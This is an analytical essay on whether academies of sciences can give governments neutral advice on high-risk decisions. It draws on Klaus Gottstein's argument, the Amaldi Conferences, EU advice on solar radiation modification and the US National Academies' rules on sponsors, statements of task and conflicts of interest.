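# Neutral Scientific Advice on High-Risk Decisions: The Case for Academies and the Objections to It

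## Academies, governments and what "neutral" can mean

Government ministers ask for scientific advice on food safety, epidemics, nuclear weapons and climate, mostly because they cannot judge the facts on their own. One of the bodies they ask is the academy of sciences, a self-governing society of scholars whose members elect new ones for their research. Supporters of academies say they can give neutral advice, meaning advice that reports facts, uncertainties and options without favouring any party's goals. Philosophers, political scientists and scientists disagree about whether such advice is possible and whether it would be desirable.

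### What an academy is

One example is the US National Academy of Sciences, a private nonprofit with a congressional charter that Abraham Lincoln signed in 1863. In April 2026 it announced the election of 120 members and 25 international members, bringing the totals to 2,705 members and 557 international members. Scholars are elected for original research in fields from astronomy to economics, and the government has no vote. The academy advises the federal government together with its sister academies for engineering and medicine.

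More than 150 academies belong to the InterAcademy Partnership, their global network. According to the partnership's *Become a Member*, an applicant must choose its own members on merit, by a procedure set by existing members or a selection committee. The partnership's *Science Advice* attributes the credibility of academies to their members' scientific excellence and to the academies' freedom from vested political and commercial interests. This claim of freedom is the academies' own and needs some care, since national governments founded many of them and most still take some money from government, industry or professional associations.

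Academies also differ in how much they advise. *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future* (2011), a history of a series of meetings on global security, records what scientists from several countries told each other about this. The Swedish academy advised its government only on limited scientific questions and left military matters to specialised institutes. Danish academicians advised only as individuals. The US academy had a standing committee on international security and arms control. Arguments about what academies can do for a government therefore rely heavily on the academies that advise regularly.

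### Other kinds of adviser

A chief scientific adviser is a single scientist appointed by a head of government or minister. The European Union tried this in December 2011, when the President of the European Commission, the EU's executive, gave the post to the microbiologist Anne Glover. Allegra (2026) recounts in *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions* that Glover had direct access to the President but few resources. She was drawn into public quarrels over pesticides and genetically modified organisms, and the Commission distanced itself from her views. Several campaign groups complained that the arrangement gave too much power to one unaccountable person. The next Commission let the post lapse in 2014.

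Ministers choose the members of government-appointed committees, and usually the questions too. *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* (Gottstein and Matz, 2007) grants that such committees often help with clear-cut questions, but points out that many have no authority to answer questions they have not been asked. Dangers that politicians have not noticed, or would rather not discuss before an election, can then go unexamined.

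A think tank is a publicly or privately funded research institute whose managers hire its staff. A campaign group exists to promote a cause, and nobody expects it to make the other side's case. Private associations of scientists, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, are harder to classify. Their members may be as expert as any academy member, but they join because they already share a concern.

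### One request, from question to report

On 3 August 2023 the European Commission posed a question about solar radiation modification, which covers proposals for cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. *Solar Radiation Modification* (2023), the scoping paper from the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, asks how to handle the risks and opportunities of research on these methods and of their possible use, and how both could be governed.

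The question went to a body that the EU had set up in 2015, after the trouble with the single adviser. It has three parts: a group of up to seven Chief Scientific Advisors, a consortium of European academies called SAPEA, and a small secretariat of Commission officials. SAPEA reviewed the evidence. It chose a working group of 20 experts from 101 nominations, and the group met ten times over eight months. Outside experts criticised a draft at a SAPEA workshop in March 2024, where the keynote speaker thought it too negative about the usefulness of climate models. Four reviewers then examined the text, and SAPEA published *Solar radiation modification* (2024) on 9 December.

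The working group worded most of its policy options as things the EU "could" do. For example, the EU could make research on these methods a funding priority, or it could decline to fund any. This is options advice, which lists the possible courses of action, ideally with the risks, costs and benefits of each, and recommends none. The Chief Scientific Advisors made the recommendations in a separate and much shorter opinion published on the same day. One of them, Nebojša Nakićenović, listed its five main recommendations in an interview, Academia Europaea's *Scientific advice on Solar Radiation Modification*. They include a moratorium on deployment for at least five or ten years. The division of labour is less tidy in practice, since the two documents take shape largely in parallel, as Allegra notes.

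### What makes a decision complex and high-risk

Some decisions need little more from science than a good forecast. When a tornado approaches, everyone wants to survive, and once people know its path they mostly know what to do. Decisions about solar radiation modification are at the other extreme, for reasons that also apply to nuclear weapons and epidemics.

No single discipline covers it. Atmospheric physicists can estimate the cooling, but lawyers are needed to judge whether a state may lawfully cause it, and political scientists to judge whether rival states would tolerate it. Gottstein and Matz add that the same term may mean different things in different fields, so specialists can misunderstand one another without noticing.

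The evidence is also incomplete and may stay that way. Because nobody has deliberately cooled the planet, scientists rely on computer models and imperfect analogues, such as volcanic eruptions and the bright tracks that ships leave in clouds. Several members of the SAPEA working group doubted that any amount of research, including field trials, could remove the deepest uncertainties about worldwide use.

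A government might be unable to reverse a mistaken decision to start a large programme. The programme might have to run for decades or even centuries, because a sudden stop would bring rapid warming, which climate scientists call the termination effect.

The gains and losses would also fall on different people. The keynote speaker at the SAPEA workshop warned that cooling the Earth would reduce summer rain over the monsoon regions of India and China. *Top Scientists Advise European Commission on Solar Radiation Modification Technologies*, from the European federation of academies ALLEA, calls for global governance that represents everyone affected and can compensate those who are harmed, but no such system exists.

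The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz described such situations in 1993 as ones where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". Of these four features, urgency varies most. Roussos (2023) observes in *Roles for scientists in policymaking* that Covid-19 caused harm within months, while climate change does so over decades. The dispute over values makes neutrality hard. According to the OECD's *Scientific Advice for Policy Making*, scientific evidence is rarely the only consideration in a policy decision. When people also disagree about which losses matter most, two governments can accept the same evidence and reasonably do opposite things.

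### Four things people call neutrality

Roussos complains that discussions of the neutral adviser lump together money, personal bias, political ideology and moral commitment. "Neutral" can refer to at least four separate properties.

- Independence is freedom from control by those who pay for the advice or gain from it. An academy has it if the ministry that commissioned a study cannot stop an embarrassing result from appearing.
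- Balance is a matter of choosing a committee so that no single viewpoint or discipline dominates. The solar radiation group included people who carry out research that others want governments to prohibit.
- Neutrality between political goals means favouring no party's aims. The same group set out the option of funding research beside the option of refusing to.
- Freedom from value judgements means leaving out any verdict on what is good, fair or worth risking, as opposed to what is the case. An estimate of how far a given quantity of particles would cool the Earth is, on its face, free of them.

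The Commission's own question fails that last test. Its scoping paper describes deployment, at the current state of development, as "an unacceptable risk for humans and the environment". The size of the risk may be a scientific matter, but whether to accept it is a value judgement, and officials had made that judgement before the academies convened any experts.

Roussos gives a simplified example of where such judgements enter. London's flood barrier protects the city against a flood with a one per cent chance of occurring in any year, but it will no longer do so if the sea rises more than 30 centimetres. The authorities can keep it, build a barrier that can handle a rise of up to 70 centimetres, or pay more for a taller one.

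| | Rise below 30 cm | Rise of 30–70 cm | Rise above 70 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present barrier | Protection holds | Damaging floods | Catastrophic floods |
| Build for up to 70 cm | Safe, but not needed | Safe at a fair price | Money wasted, damaging floods |
| Build taller | Safe, but not needed | Safe, but more than needed | Safe, and needed |

Scientists can estimate how likely each column is and can help to work out what belongs in each cell, but the table does not show which row to choose. That depends on how bad a flood is compared with a wasted budget, and on whether a one per cent yearly chance counts as safe. Engineers who take the one per cent standard from their client and name the cheapest barrier that meets it are giving conditional advice, meaning advice on how best to reach a given goal. Even if they favour no political party, their answer depends on somebody's judgement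 about tolerable risk.

Financial independence does not guarantee neutrality, since a campaign group may take no money from government or industry and still be thoroughly partisan. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Civil society groups decry recommendations to EU on Solar Radiation Modification* (2024) reported that Indigenous and climate justice groups protested that the advice risked legitimising the technology. Critics have also accused academies of taking sides. In 2006 a senior manager at the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, wrote to the British arm of Exxon Mobil to criticise it for funding organisations that misinformed the public about climate change. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. objected, telling Physics World that few organisations were able to rise above such skirmishes. A vice president of the society replied that an individual had written the letter and that the society's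 policy statements go through extensive review. That reply addresses who was speaking, but leaves open whether an academy that corrects a company in public has given up its neutrality or merely defended the evidence.

Balance does not guarantee independence. A minister could appoint a supporter and an opponent of every option and still dismiss them all if he disliked their draft. Balance within a field is also not the same as balance across society. The chairs of the solar radiation group admitted in their preface that people who study the subject are self-selected, and tend to worry about climate change and to think these methods worth examining. *Improving Scientific Advice to Government*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, suggests that pursuing balance may also lower the quality of advice. It describes how US academy panels became more neutral and more balanced in the interests they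 represent, until their meetings began to resemble public hearings.

Even "independence" is ambiguous unless we specify from whom. After the food scares of the 1990s, European reformers promised independent experts but, in Allegra's account, did not make clear whether they meant independent of industry or of politicians. An academy could easily be independent of one but not the other.

### Honest brokers and stealth advocates

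Most later writers describe what advisers do in Pielke's terms, which he illustrates with a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. A "pure scientist" hands over research on nutrition and leaves. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as where the nearest vegan restaurant is. An "issue advocate" urges one restaurant, or one kind of food. An "honest broker" describes all the relevant restaurants, adds information that helps in comparing them, and lets the visitor choose. Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* defines the broker by the wish to clarify, or sometimes expand, the range of options, and compares the role to a travel website.

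Pielke does not condemn open advocacy, which he considers fundamental to a healthy democracy. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* describes the climate scientist James Hansen as an issue advocate when he argued that solving the climate crisis requires nuclear energy. Anyone could see what Hansen was recommending. Pielke objects to stealth advocates, who promote a policy while claiming only to report the science. Readers cannot allow for these advisers' politics because they do not know about them. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, Pielke has accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, of stealth advocacy. This charge is easy to make and hard to disprove because it concerns what an adviser conceals.

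Academies can fit more than one of Pielke's roles. He gives their committees as a familiar example of science arbiters, who answer the questions put to them. He also thinks committees make the best honest brokers, since no individual knows everything relevant or is free of bias. In his terms, the solar radiation working group acted largely as an honest broker, while the Chief Scientific Advisors openly narrowed the choice by calling for a moratorium.

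### The question in dispute

The physicist Klaus Gottstein told a conference of academies in 1993 that an academy can advise a government on a complex, high-risk decision without favouring any political goal, provided the scientists set out options and risks and leave the choice to politicians. Some philosophers reply that the findings themselves depend on value judgements, because deciding when evidence is strong enough to accept a finding involves judging which errors would be worse. Other critics are more concerned about who selects the questions and options, and they do not want experts to do this alone. Still others think restraint is the wrong aim when a catastrophe is possible, and that advisers who see the danger and know what would reduce it should warn of it and recommend a course of action.

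## The argument that academies can advise neutrally

Gottstein presented his paper "The need for neutral scientific advice in complex situations of high risk" in Rome on 29 September 1993. The conference programme, the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei's *VI Edoardo Amaldi Conference* (1993), lists it in a session on what academies could do for arms control and security. Gottstein began as a particle physicist and moved towards politics in mid-career. An obituary, the Max Planck Institute for Physics' *Mourning for Professor Dr. Klaus Gottstein*, records that he was science attaché at the German embassy in Washington from 1971 to 1974 and later directed a research unit on the relationship between science and politics. By 1993 he had spent seven years trying to interest European academies in nuclear arms control. His argument extends a way of working he knew from that field to other dangers.

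### The premises

The version below is reconstructed from two of Gottstein's later works, a 2004 conference paper he presented with Matz and his history, *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future*.

1. Political leaders face dangers that affect one another, such as nuclear proliferation, climate change and mass migration, and they cannot analyse these dangers alone.
2. Experts whom a government appoints usually answer only the questions it asks.
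3. In secret fields, such as nuclear weapons and space technology, nearly all the experts work for the state.
4. Academies have access to the widest range of disciplines, and their members can check the facts and assumptions on which officials rely.
5. Academies can list the options for action, with the risks, costs and benefits of each, and leave the choice to politicians.

Conclusion: academies can give governments advice on complex, high-risk decisions that favours no party's goals, and governments are unlikely to get such advice elsewhere.

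Gottstein is most concerned about the links between problems. The best solution to one problem sometimes makes another harder to solve, so a government that consults separate specialists on each may receive recommendations that it cannot carry out together.

His complaint about government experts extends to international bodies. Gottstein and Matz, who was a lawyer at a Max Planck institute for international law, point to the expert bodies that advise the parties to the UN conventions on biodiversity and climate change. Their members are government representatives, who aren't necessarily expected to depart from their governments' political line.

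The argument is strongest when governments keep information secret. A parliamentary committee that doubts a defence ministry's figures on warheads needs someone who understands warheads and does not work for the ministry. Gottstein and Matz say that academies and scientific societies have a responsibility to form committees of independent experts, who can study the work of government experts and criticise it if necessary.

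The claim about the range of disciplines is weaker, at least for any single academy. The physicist Rudolf Peierls told a meeting in 1988 that the Royal Society had only natural scientists as members. At the same meeting, the chairman of the US academy's arms control committee said that half of the committee's members did not belong to the academy. Gottstein answers that outside specialists will generally help when a national academy asks them, so academies together offer the best access to the whole of current knowledge. But he had doubts about how well they use that access. By 2010 the academies' global network had issued statements on twelve subjects, from population growth to tropical forests, and it seemed to him that the network had neglected the connections between them.

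Gottstein and Matz would reserve expert commissions for questions that are both important and difficult, because they accept that decision-making would become intolerably slow if a commission had to study every question.

The argument depends mostly on its last premise. If academies cannot describe the options and stop there, they may still be expert and independent, but they are not neutral between political goals.

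### When advisers may say what to do

Gottstein and Matz argue that, as a general rule, scientific advisers should not suggest what a government ought to do unless they know precisely which goal it wants to reach and which "boundary conditions" it wants to observe. Boundary conditions are limits on an acceptable solution, such as a budget, a deadline or a treaty. Their reason is that what to do is a political question, not a scientific one.

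An adviser who does not know the goal should therefore give options advice. The adviser should make conservative estimates that include long-term side effects in other fields, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind any forecast. The adviser can also report who would gain and who would lose, such as whether most of the burden would fall on one country or on a later generation, without deciding whether that is fair. An adviser who knows the goal and its limits can give conditional advice.

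After the 2004 talk a participant, Professor Haeckel, asked why governments need scientific advice if they already know what they want to do. Gottstein replied that governments with a clear goal, such as putting a man on the moon, often do not know how to reach it. At other times they do not know what to do at all, which he thought was true of Germany's economic troubles at the time. In such cases, he said, economists could describe several options and estimate how likely each was to cause, say, more unemployment, and the government could decide which risks to accept.

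In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defence against nuclear missiles. As Gottstein describes it, Reagan wanted to protect the United States from any enemy rocket. Because this goal was definite, scientists could assess whether it was achievable without having to say whether missile defence was desirable. They said that a defence could stop some incoming rockets, but that stopping all of them would be too expensive to be possible in practice.

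The answer depends heavily on how the goal is worded. If Reagan had wanted only to stop enough rockets to make an attack less attractive, the same physics might have supported a different answer, which is a good reason to insist on a precise goal. The example also contains a small slip, because "too expensive" is a judgement about what protection is worth unless the government has set a budget. Under a strict reading of Gottstein's rule, the scientists should have given Reagan a cost estimate for each level of protection and let him decide what was too much.

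The other quarrel was over a research reactor near Munich. The Bavarian government wanted to build it, and the federal government, which had other priorities, opposed it. According to Gottstein, the scientists on both sides agreed that the reactor could be built and essentially agreed on the technical aspects. One side held that the benefits outweighed the risks, while the other held that the risks were small but still unacceptable. Gottstein calls both positions political judgements.

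An academy could have given the two governments a single account of the risks and benefits that neither had a technical reason to reject. They would still have disagreed about the reactor, but they could no longer have presented the disagreement as one about engineering. This benefit is modest but useful, because people who think they are arguing about facts may keep looking for better facts when they need a vote or a compromise.

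Gottstein chose cases that favour his argument: the scientists near Munich accepted roughly the same estimate of the danger, and on his account the scientific answer to Reagan was not in dispute. He gives no example in which experts disagree about the size of a risk and divide along the same lines as their employers. An academy would find it much harder to separate facts from politics in such a case.

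### From arms control to a general method

The method came from the US National Academy of Sciences, which created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980. The committee answered requests from the government and Congress and studied questions on its own initiative. In autumn 1985, the Deputy Secretary of State invited it to hold regular seminars for him and other senior officials.

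Its main activity in those years was a series of private talks with a similar group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The two groups first met in Moscow in June 1981 and had met eight times by April 1986, for two to four days each time. In June 1985 they discussed biological weapons, weapons in space, the stability of strategic forces and the limits set by the treaty on anti-missile systems. The meetings were unofficial. Both sides agreed to issue no joint statements or public reports so that people could speak frankly, but the Americans kept their government fully informed.

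This privacy is hard to reconcile with transparency, another of Gottstein's principles. He and Matz call it the overriding principle of independent advice and want the public to know whom a government consulted, what the advisers recommended and how politicians responded. The best defence of the Soviet talks is that they were preparation for advice, not advice itself. CISAC members reviewed weapons programmes and current negotiations for the meetings, which left them better able to advise Washington afterwards.

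CISAC also went further than Gottstein's rule would allow. Its terms of reference directed it to reduce the threat of nuclear war and to seek limits on destabilising weapons without weakening the essential security of any nation. They also listed "recommendations" among its outputs. The academy wrote these terms itself, so although its advice could count as conditional on the goal they set, Gottstein's rule implies that the goal comes from the government. This difference may have mattered little in practice, because the goal of avoiding nuclear war is so widely shared, but it would matter more on a subject where people disagree about goals.

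In February 1986 CISAC invited about a dozen European scientists to a single exploratory meeting in Washington, where the two sides would share information about their work on arms control. Eleven came in June, including Gottstein, and at the end of the meeting their hosts asked them to consider how European scientists could form a counterpart to CISAC. Most European academies hesitated, so the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, vice president of Italy's national academy, the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, asked other academies only to let interested members come to Rome as individuals. Forty-six scientists attended the meeting in June 1988, which later became known as the first Amaldi Conference.

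Amaldi kept the press out and asked participants not to attribute remarks to anyone by name. For the 1989 conference he added that the aim was neither to negotiate a consensus nor to influence the political process. Under guidelines that participants agreed in 1992, and that Amaldi's successor Giorgio Salvini edited for the 1993 meeting, each meeting was now to aim at consensus, but still not at declarations. Participants were to discuss problems in a "conflict solving" spirit, not defend their governments' positions, and report the results to those governments. Governments and international organisations could send in questions.

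The guidelines limited the conferences to international security and arms control and excluded purely ecological, economic or political issues, apart from a limited "window" for other relevant problems. Gottstein counts his 1993 paper among the contributions accepted under this exception. At a planning meeting in December 1992, he suggested that academies use the same model for other urgent global problems. Wolfgang Panofsky, the American physicist who chaired CISAC, advised them to write well-prepared papers on narrow subjects instead.

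Gottstein persisted, and in 1994 he proposed international studies of the causes of global problems. The studies would soberly set out the options, including doing nothing, and the likely consequences of each, without making recommendations. He later wrote with regret that organising this would have been a full-time job and that he had not found the strength for it. The window sessions never treated another global threat as thoroughly as the conferences treated nuclear weapons, and by 2010 there was still no European CISAC. So the Amaldi Conferences offer some experience of academies discussing arms control, but very little evidence that the same method works for climate or epidemics.

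### Academies that said they had no mandate

After the Washington meeting, the president of the US academy asked the Max Planck Society, which runs many of Germany's leading research institutes, to help organise a European group. The society's president, the chemist Heinz Staab, told Gottstein that it, unlike the US academy, had no mandate to advise the government. The Royal Society and the French Académie des Sciences apparently gave similarly evasive answers, saying they had no mandate for political problems. Only the Lincei promptly set up a committee on the American model.

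The resistance softened somewhat. By the summer of 1987 the Royal Society had asked three of its fellows to study the American proposal, and they considered strictly scientific work on subjects such as chemical warfare. Staab approved of this caution and preferred it to the approach of the Italians, who in his view had gone public before they had any serious results. In 1988 both societies still declined to take part as institutions, but they did not object to individual members going to Rome.

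A learned society that depends on public money and the goodwill of every party has a reasonable case for staying out, because it has a lot to lose and even choosing nuclear weapons as a subject may look political. Gottstein's rule partly answers this concern, since an academy that only sets out options can say that it leaves the politics to others. His colleagues were divided on this. At the 1989 conference, one participant recalled that the founders of the Royal Society had decided to keep out of politics, but argued that the world had changed since the seventeenth century and now had problems that needed scientific advice. Another warned that academies would strengthen hostility to science if they ignored urgent problems.

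An episode from just before the Washington meeting shows what can happen when a scientific body keeps silent. Sachse (2023), in *Wissenschaft und Diplomatie*, draws on archival records to describe how the Max Planck Society dealt with Reagan's missile defence plan. In June 1985 two prominent Social Democrats, Peter Glotz and the former chancellor Helmut Schmidt, wanted the society's senate to give them a scientific assessment of the plan. Staab refused, saying that the society could not provide one with the information it had and was not competent to advise in this field. He privately doubted that the plan was feasible but would not say so as president.

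Eckehart Speth, who worked at one of the society's institutes, then proposed a committee to acquire the necessary knowledge and perhaps write a statement for the government. Staab opposed this too. He said that if science owed the public such information, providing it was a job for a national academy, which West Germany did not have. The society's section for chemistry, physics and technology rejected the proposal in January 1986 by six votes to none, with six abstentions.

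Politicians turned to scientists who were willing to talk. The Social Democrats invited the physicist Hans-Peter Dürr, a member of the society and a well-known opponent of the plan, to a workshop on it, and two parliamentary committees later invited him to a hearing. A foreign ministry official who reported on the workshop wrote that every speaker on the podium opposed the plan and that many argued with missionary zeal. The ministry had its own interest in the matter, but the report fits Gottstein's general worry. Science remained part of the debate, but the society's silence left more of the talking to people with declared positions.

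The same episode raises a difficulty for his claim that academies can check official assumptions. If Staab was right that outsiders lacked the necessary information, a committee of academicians could have done little better. Sachse is sceptical of this excuse and describes the outcome as a victory for opportune ignorance. She says Dürr, Gottstein and a third colleague in the society could have informed the senate. Part of the question could also be answered from physics that was not secret. But official secrecy clearly limits what outsiders can check, and the US academy had the advantage of a government willing to talk to it.

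### The contrast with Pugwash

The Pugwash Conferences are private international meetings at which scientists and public figures discuss how to reduce the danger of war. Gottstein became chairman of the German Pugwash group in 1976 and went to 42 Pugwash meetings, according to *Klaus Gottstein* (2020), an obituary from the Vereinigung Deutscher Wissenschaftler, the federation of German scientists.

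In a 1989 report to Staab, he argued that Pugwash suffered from having two goals that were often incompatible. It wanted to advise governments, but also to inform the public and, in some cases, to lead protests against government actions it considered dangerous. Officials are unlikely to speak openly to someone who may soon criticise them in the newspapers. He thought academies could avoid this conflict if they concentrated on scientific problems and did not try to influence the public directly. A participant at that year's conference likewise said that academies could do factual work because their governments trusted them.

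Gottstein and Matz also draw a formal distinction between Pugwash, which people attend as private individuals, and the Amaldi Conferences, which they attend as delegates of their academies. This distinction is a little too sharp, because Amaldi told the first participants that their opinions were their own and would not commit their academies, and he took his rules on the press and on attribution from Pugwash.

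The record does not clearly favour the academies either. Gottstein and Matz credit Pugwash with helping to lay the groundwork for five arms control treaties between 1963 and 1993, from the partial ban on nuclear tests to the ban on chemical weapons. They list no comparable results for the Amaldi Conferences and say the conferences could be more effective. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Pugwash was active when East and West had few other unofficial channels, and influence of this kind is very hard to prove. Still, if Pugwash helped to bring about several treaties while also campaigning publicly, then public campaigning does not prevent a body from advising governments effectively.

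### Why governments ignore advice

Gottstein and Matz think most politicians prefer their own plans and listen to scientists mainly when the scientists agree with them. They give five reasons why a government may ignore advice.

- Following it would require unpopular measures that could cost the next election.
- The opposition has already adopted it, so accepting it would look like giving in.
- The explanation is unintelligible or missing, which makes politicians suspect that the advice rests on doubtful assumptions or pursues a single goal without regard to side effects.
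- It leaves out things that successful politicians have to consider, often because nobody has combined the advice of the separate disciplines.
- It arrives at the wrong time or goes to the wrong person.

They blame advisers for part of this. Scientific institutions often issue an isolated warning or recommendation instead of a survey of the options, and a politician can easily evade it by pointing to a benefit of the criticised policy. If scientists say only that a factory pollutes a river, for example, the minister can talk about jobs. A report that covers jobs and pollution for every option leaves less room for this reply. On this view, neutrality is proper and also makes advice harder to dismiss.

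The claim is plausible, but Gottstein and Matz do not test it, for instance by comparing what happened to reports that recommended a course of action with what happened to those that listed options. Listing options might also make evasion easier, since a government can choose the most convenient one and say that scientists included it. Better advice could in principle remove the last three listed causes. It might help a little with the opposition, because a full set of options is not tied to any one party. It can do almost nothing about voters' dislike of a measure, and Gottstein's remedy for that problem goes well beyond his own rule.

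### Sounding the alarm and persuading the public

Gottstein and Matz argue that when signs of danger appear and the authorities seem not to notice, scientific institutions have a duty to speak up without being asked. They should point out the facts and possible consequences and "specify the available remedies, if there are any". One precedent came up at the 1988 meeting in Rome. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's academy, had sent the governments of all the nuclear powers a document on the consequences of nuclear war, signed by 35 of its members.

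This duty is compatible with the rule. An academy that reports a danger still leaves the choice open if it lists all the remedies and their drawbacks. Deciding that a danger is serious enough to raise is partly a value judgement, but most people would accept that judgement when the danger is nuclear war.

Gottstein and Matz also give scientists a role that is much harder to reconcile with neutrality. They write that when politicians find a necessary solution unacceptable, scientists should study the obstacles and how the public might be "informed and educated" so that these can be removed. They add that, if necessary, the public "must be convinced" that the advice is sound and that politicians should follow it if they want to keep public support. In his history, Gottstein likewise says that the most effective way to overcome political obstacles is often to show voters what might happen if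 the advice is ignored.

Nobody can follow advice in this sense if it only lists options, because it doesn't recommend any of them. A politician who picks any option on the list has used the advice correctly. Scientists can tell voters that a minister should follow their advice only if they have already recommended one course. Telling voters this would also put public pressure on a government, which Gottstein thought incompatible with advising when Pugwash did it.

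There are two ways to defend Gottstein's position. One is to read the advice as conditional. Suppose almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe and only one of the available courses would avoid it. Scientists could then tell the public that anyone who shares this goal must support that course, without adding a goal of their own. Gottstein seems to have such cases in mind when he calls a solution "necessary" from a long-range point of view. But few decisions are like this. Conditional advice would not have helped near Munich, where both sides wanted safety and research but disagreed about how much of one to risk for the other.

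The other is a division of labour, in which academies could set out the options while individual scientists, or groups such as Pugwash, argue in public for the one they prefer. Gottstein's own career partly followed this pattern, since he represented Germany's academies at the Amaldi Conferences and also led the German Pugwash group. However, he and Matz do not divide the work this way. They say scientists have a special responsibility to work at every level, from research and the preparation of options to the media, where they should help win support for unpopular but necessary measures.

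The wording of the rule also varies. In the paper, advisers should refrain from recommending "as a general rule", which allows for exceptions, but in the discussion afterwards Gottstein said that they should "never" tell a government what to do. The looser version is easier to defend, but it leaves an academy to decide when a danger is grave enough to justify an exception, and critics of neutral advice disagree sharply about that. His argument therefore supports academies that describe options, give conditional advice and warn of dangers that nobody has asked about, but not an academy that campaigns for its own recommendation and still calls itself neutral.

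### The European academies' version

European academies have since made a similar but more cautious case. The European Academies Science Advisory Council (EASAC), through which the national academies of EU member states work together, drew up guidelines on advising policy-makers after workshops in 2010 and 2011. The guidelines describe academies as associations of outstanding scientists who can stand aside from political, industrial and other special interests and reach impartial judgements "on the science underpinning policy decisions". EASAC does not claim that academies are impartial about the policy itself, and it concedes that completely unbiased advice may be very difficult to achieve.

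EASAC also has no single rule about recommendations. It says advice may give an overview of the relevant science, interpret what the science implies for a decision, identify policy options, or suggest the options that appear most likely to succeed. Gottstein would allow the last only when the government has defined success. EASAC asks advisers and policy-makers to agree beforehand on the limits of their roles, so a ministry that wants a ranking can ask for one. This is more flexible than Gottstein's rule and probably closer to what academies do, but it makes neutrality depend on an agreement with the client.

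The same tension between advising and going public appears here in a milder form. EASAC says that if policy-makers are unreceptive, academies should consider other routes, including the media, particularly to draw attention to an issue that people outside science have not yet recognised. This resembles Gottstein's duty to raise the alarm, but EASAC does not ask academies to persuade voters that politicians should follow the academies' advice.

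EASAC gives policy-makers more influence over the choice of questions than Gottstein did. He valued academies because they could raise matters that ministers had overlooked or preferred to avoid. EASAC also wants academies to do this, but it says their advice is relevant only if they and policy-makers agree on what the issue is and what matters most in addressing it. Such an agreement makes a ministry more likely to read the report, but it also gives the ministry a say in which dangers and options the academy considers. On a politically awkward subject, the ministry may use this influence to keep some of them out.

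## How an academy tries to keep a report neutral

The three US academies, which advise jointly as the National Academies, have written rules that limit what a ministry that pays for their advice can do. These rules matter most for what the National Academies' *Consensus Studies* describes as formal advice from a committee set up for a single task. According to the Royal Irish Academy's *Discussion Paper on Science Advice in Ireland and Europe* (2020), the National Academies produce more than 200 expert studies a year, mostly at the government's request.

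### Who may ask and who may pay

A politician who has already made a decision may want an academy to endorse it. At a Dublin workshop in 2020, the philosopher Maria Baghramian described a "strategic" model of advice, in which governments use experts selectively to legitimise a choice or make a contested issue look less political.

Under their *Principles and practices that guide our work*, the National Academies refuse work that looks like advocacy or has a foregone conclusion, and they avoid sponsors whom others may see as advocates for a particular policy. They also refuse questions for which the evidence is insufficient. If they applied this rule strictly, they would turn away much of what governments most need help with, since nobody has observed a full-scale nuclear war or a deliberately cooled planet. The rule makes better sense as a ban on claiming more than the evidence supports.

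The academies also avoid projects that would require value judgements, but their instructions to reviewers are less strict. Under the National Academies' review guidelines, a report should acknowledge any conclusion that rests mainly on value judgements and give adequate reasons for it. The academies evidently expect some value judgements to appear anyway, and declaring them is a more realistic aim than avoiding them.

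Vetting sponsors does little about the influence of the largest one, the government. The watchdog group POGO points out that most of the National Academies' funding comes from the government, and the academies accept that their federal projects will change with federal priorities, as they have under every administration. An administration that dislikes a subject doesn't need to interfere with a report, because it can choose not to commission one. Academies can choose subjects for themselves, but INGSA's *The Role of National Academies in Science Advice to Governments*, the record of a 2017 workshop held by an international network for science advice, warns that academies which set their own agenda can become isolated from the problems that governments are working on.

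### The statement of task

A sponsor can also get the answer it wants by choosing the question, so the National Academies have staff and board members work with the sponsor on a statement of task, which sets out the study's questions and limits. The executive committee of the academies' governing board must then approve it. According to the National Academy of Engineering, this step often leads to changes, and the academies occasionally turn down a study because they consider it inappropriately framed.

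The boards are a weak point because they may include employees of the organisations that pay for the academies' work. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) warns that other board members may defer too much to such a person. The risk is greater if the person is senior or the academies depend heavily on that sponsor's money.

The wording of the questions determines which experts the committee needs, and reviewers later check that the report answers those questions and goes no further. If the committee discovers halfway through that it has the wrong question, it needs every sponsor's agreement to make a substantive change, so any sponsor can in effect veto it.

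Suppose a ministry asks, "Is this dam safe?" An engineer who answers yes or no has to decide how much danger the people downstream should accept, and engineering cannot settle that. The answer would not help the minister much either, since "no" could be a reason to empty the reservoir tomorrow or to schedule a repair. An academy could propose separate questions instead:

- How likely is it that the dam has a defect that could make it fail, and how good is the evidence?
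- How far would each possible measure, such as closer inspection, a lower water level, repair or removal, reduce the chance of failure or the damage from it? What would happen if the ministry did nothing?
- Who would pay for each measure, and who would live with the remaining risk?

Engineers can answer the question about defects and most of the question about measures. The question about costs needs an economist and somebody who knows the valley, because farmers may lose irrigation water when the reservoir level drops, while people downstream gain protection. The minister, rather than the committee, has to decide whether the dam is safe, with these gains and losses in view.

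Rewording does not remove every judgement. Somebody still has to draw up the list of measures, and if the ministry has ruled out removal beforehand, the committee may never examine that option. But an outsider can notice a missing measure much more easily than he can tell what standard of safety an engineer had in mind.

### Choosing the members

A report can also lose its neutrality if committee members gain from a particular answer or all start from the same view. On an archived 2016 page, the National Academies say they seek nominations from many sources, including sponsors. Members serve as individual experts and do not represent the organisations that employ them.

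Candidates must then report their interests on the National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, last revised in January 2025. With rare exceptions, the academies exclude anyone who has a current financial interest that the committee's work could affect directly and predictably. Shares, patents and business ownership count, including those held by a spouse, partner or dependent child, but diversified funds and holdings worth less than $15,000 do not. A current job, paid consultancy or board seat at an affected company counts, however small the pay. A research grant does not count if the funder awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on the research or its publication.

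The academies do not automatically disqualify candidates for their opinions or past ties. But candidates must list relevant ties from the previous five years, along with any articles, speeches or social media posts in which they took a position on a central issue. The academies publish this information when they announce the committee and again in the report.

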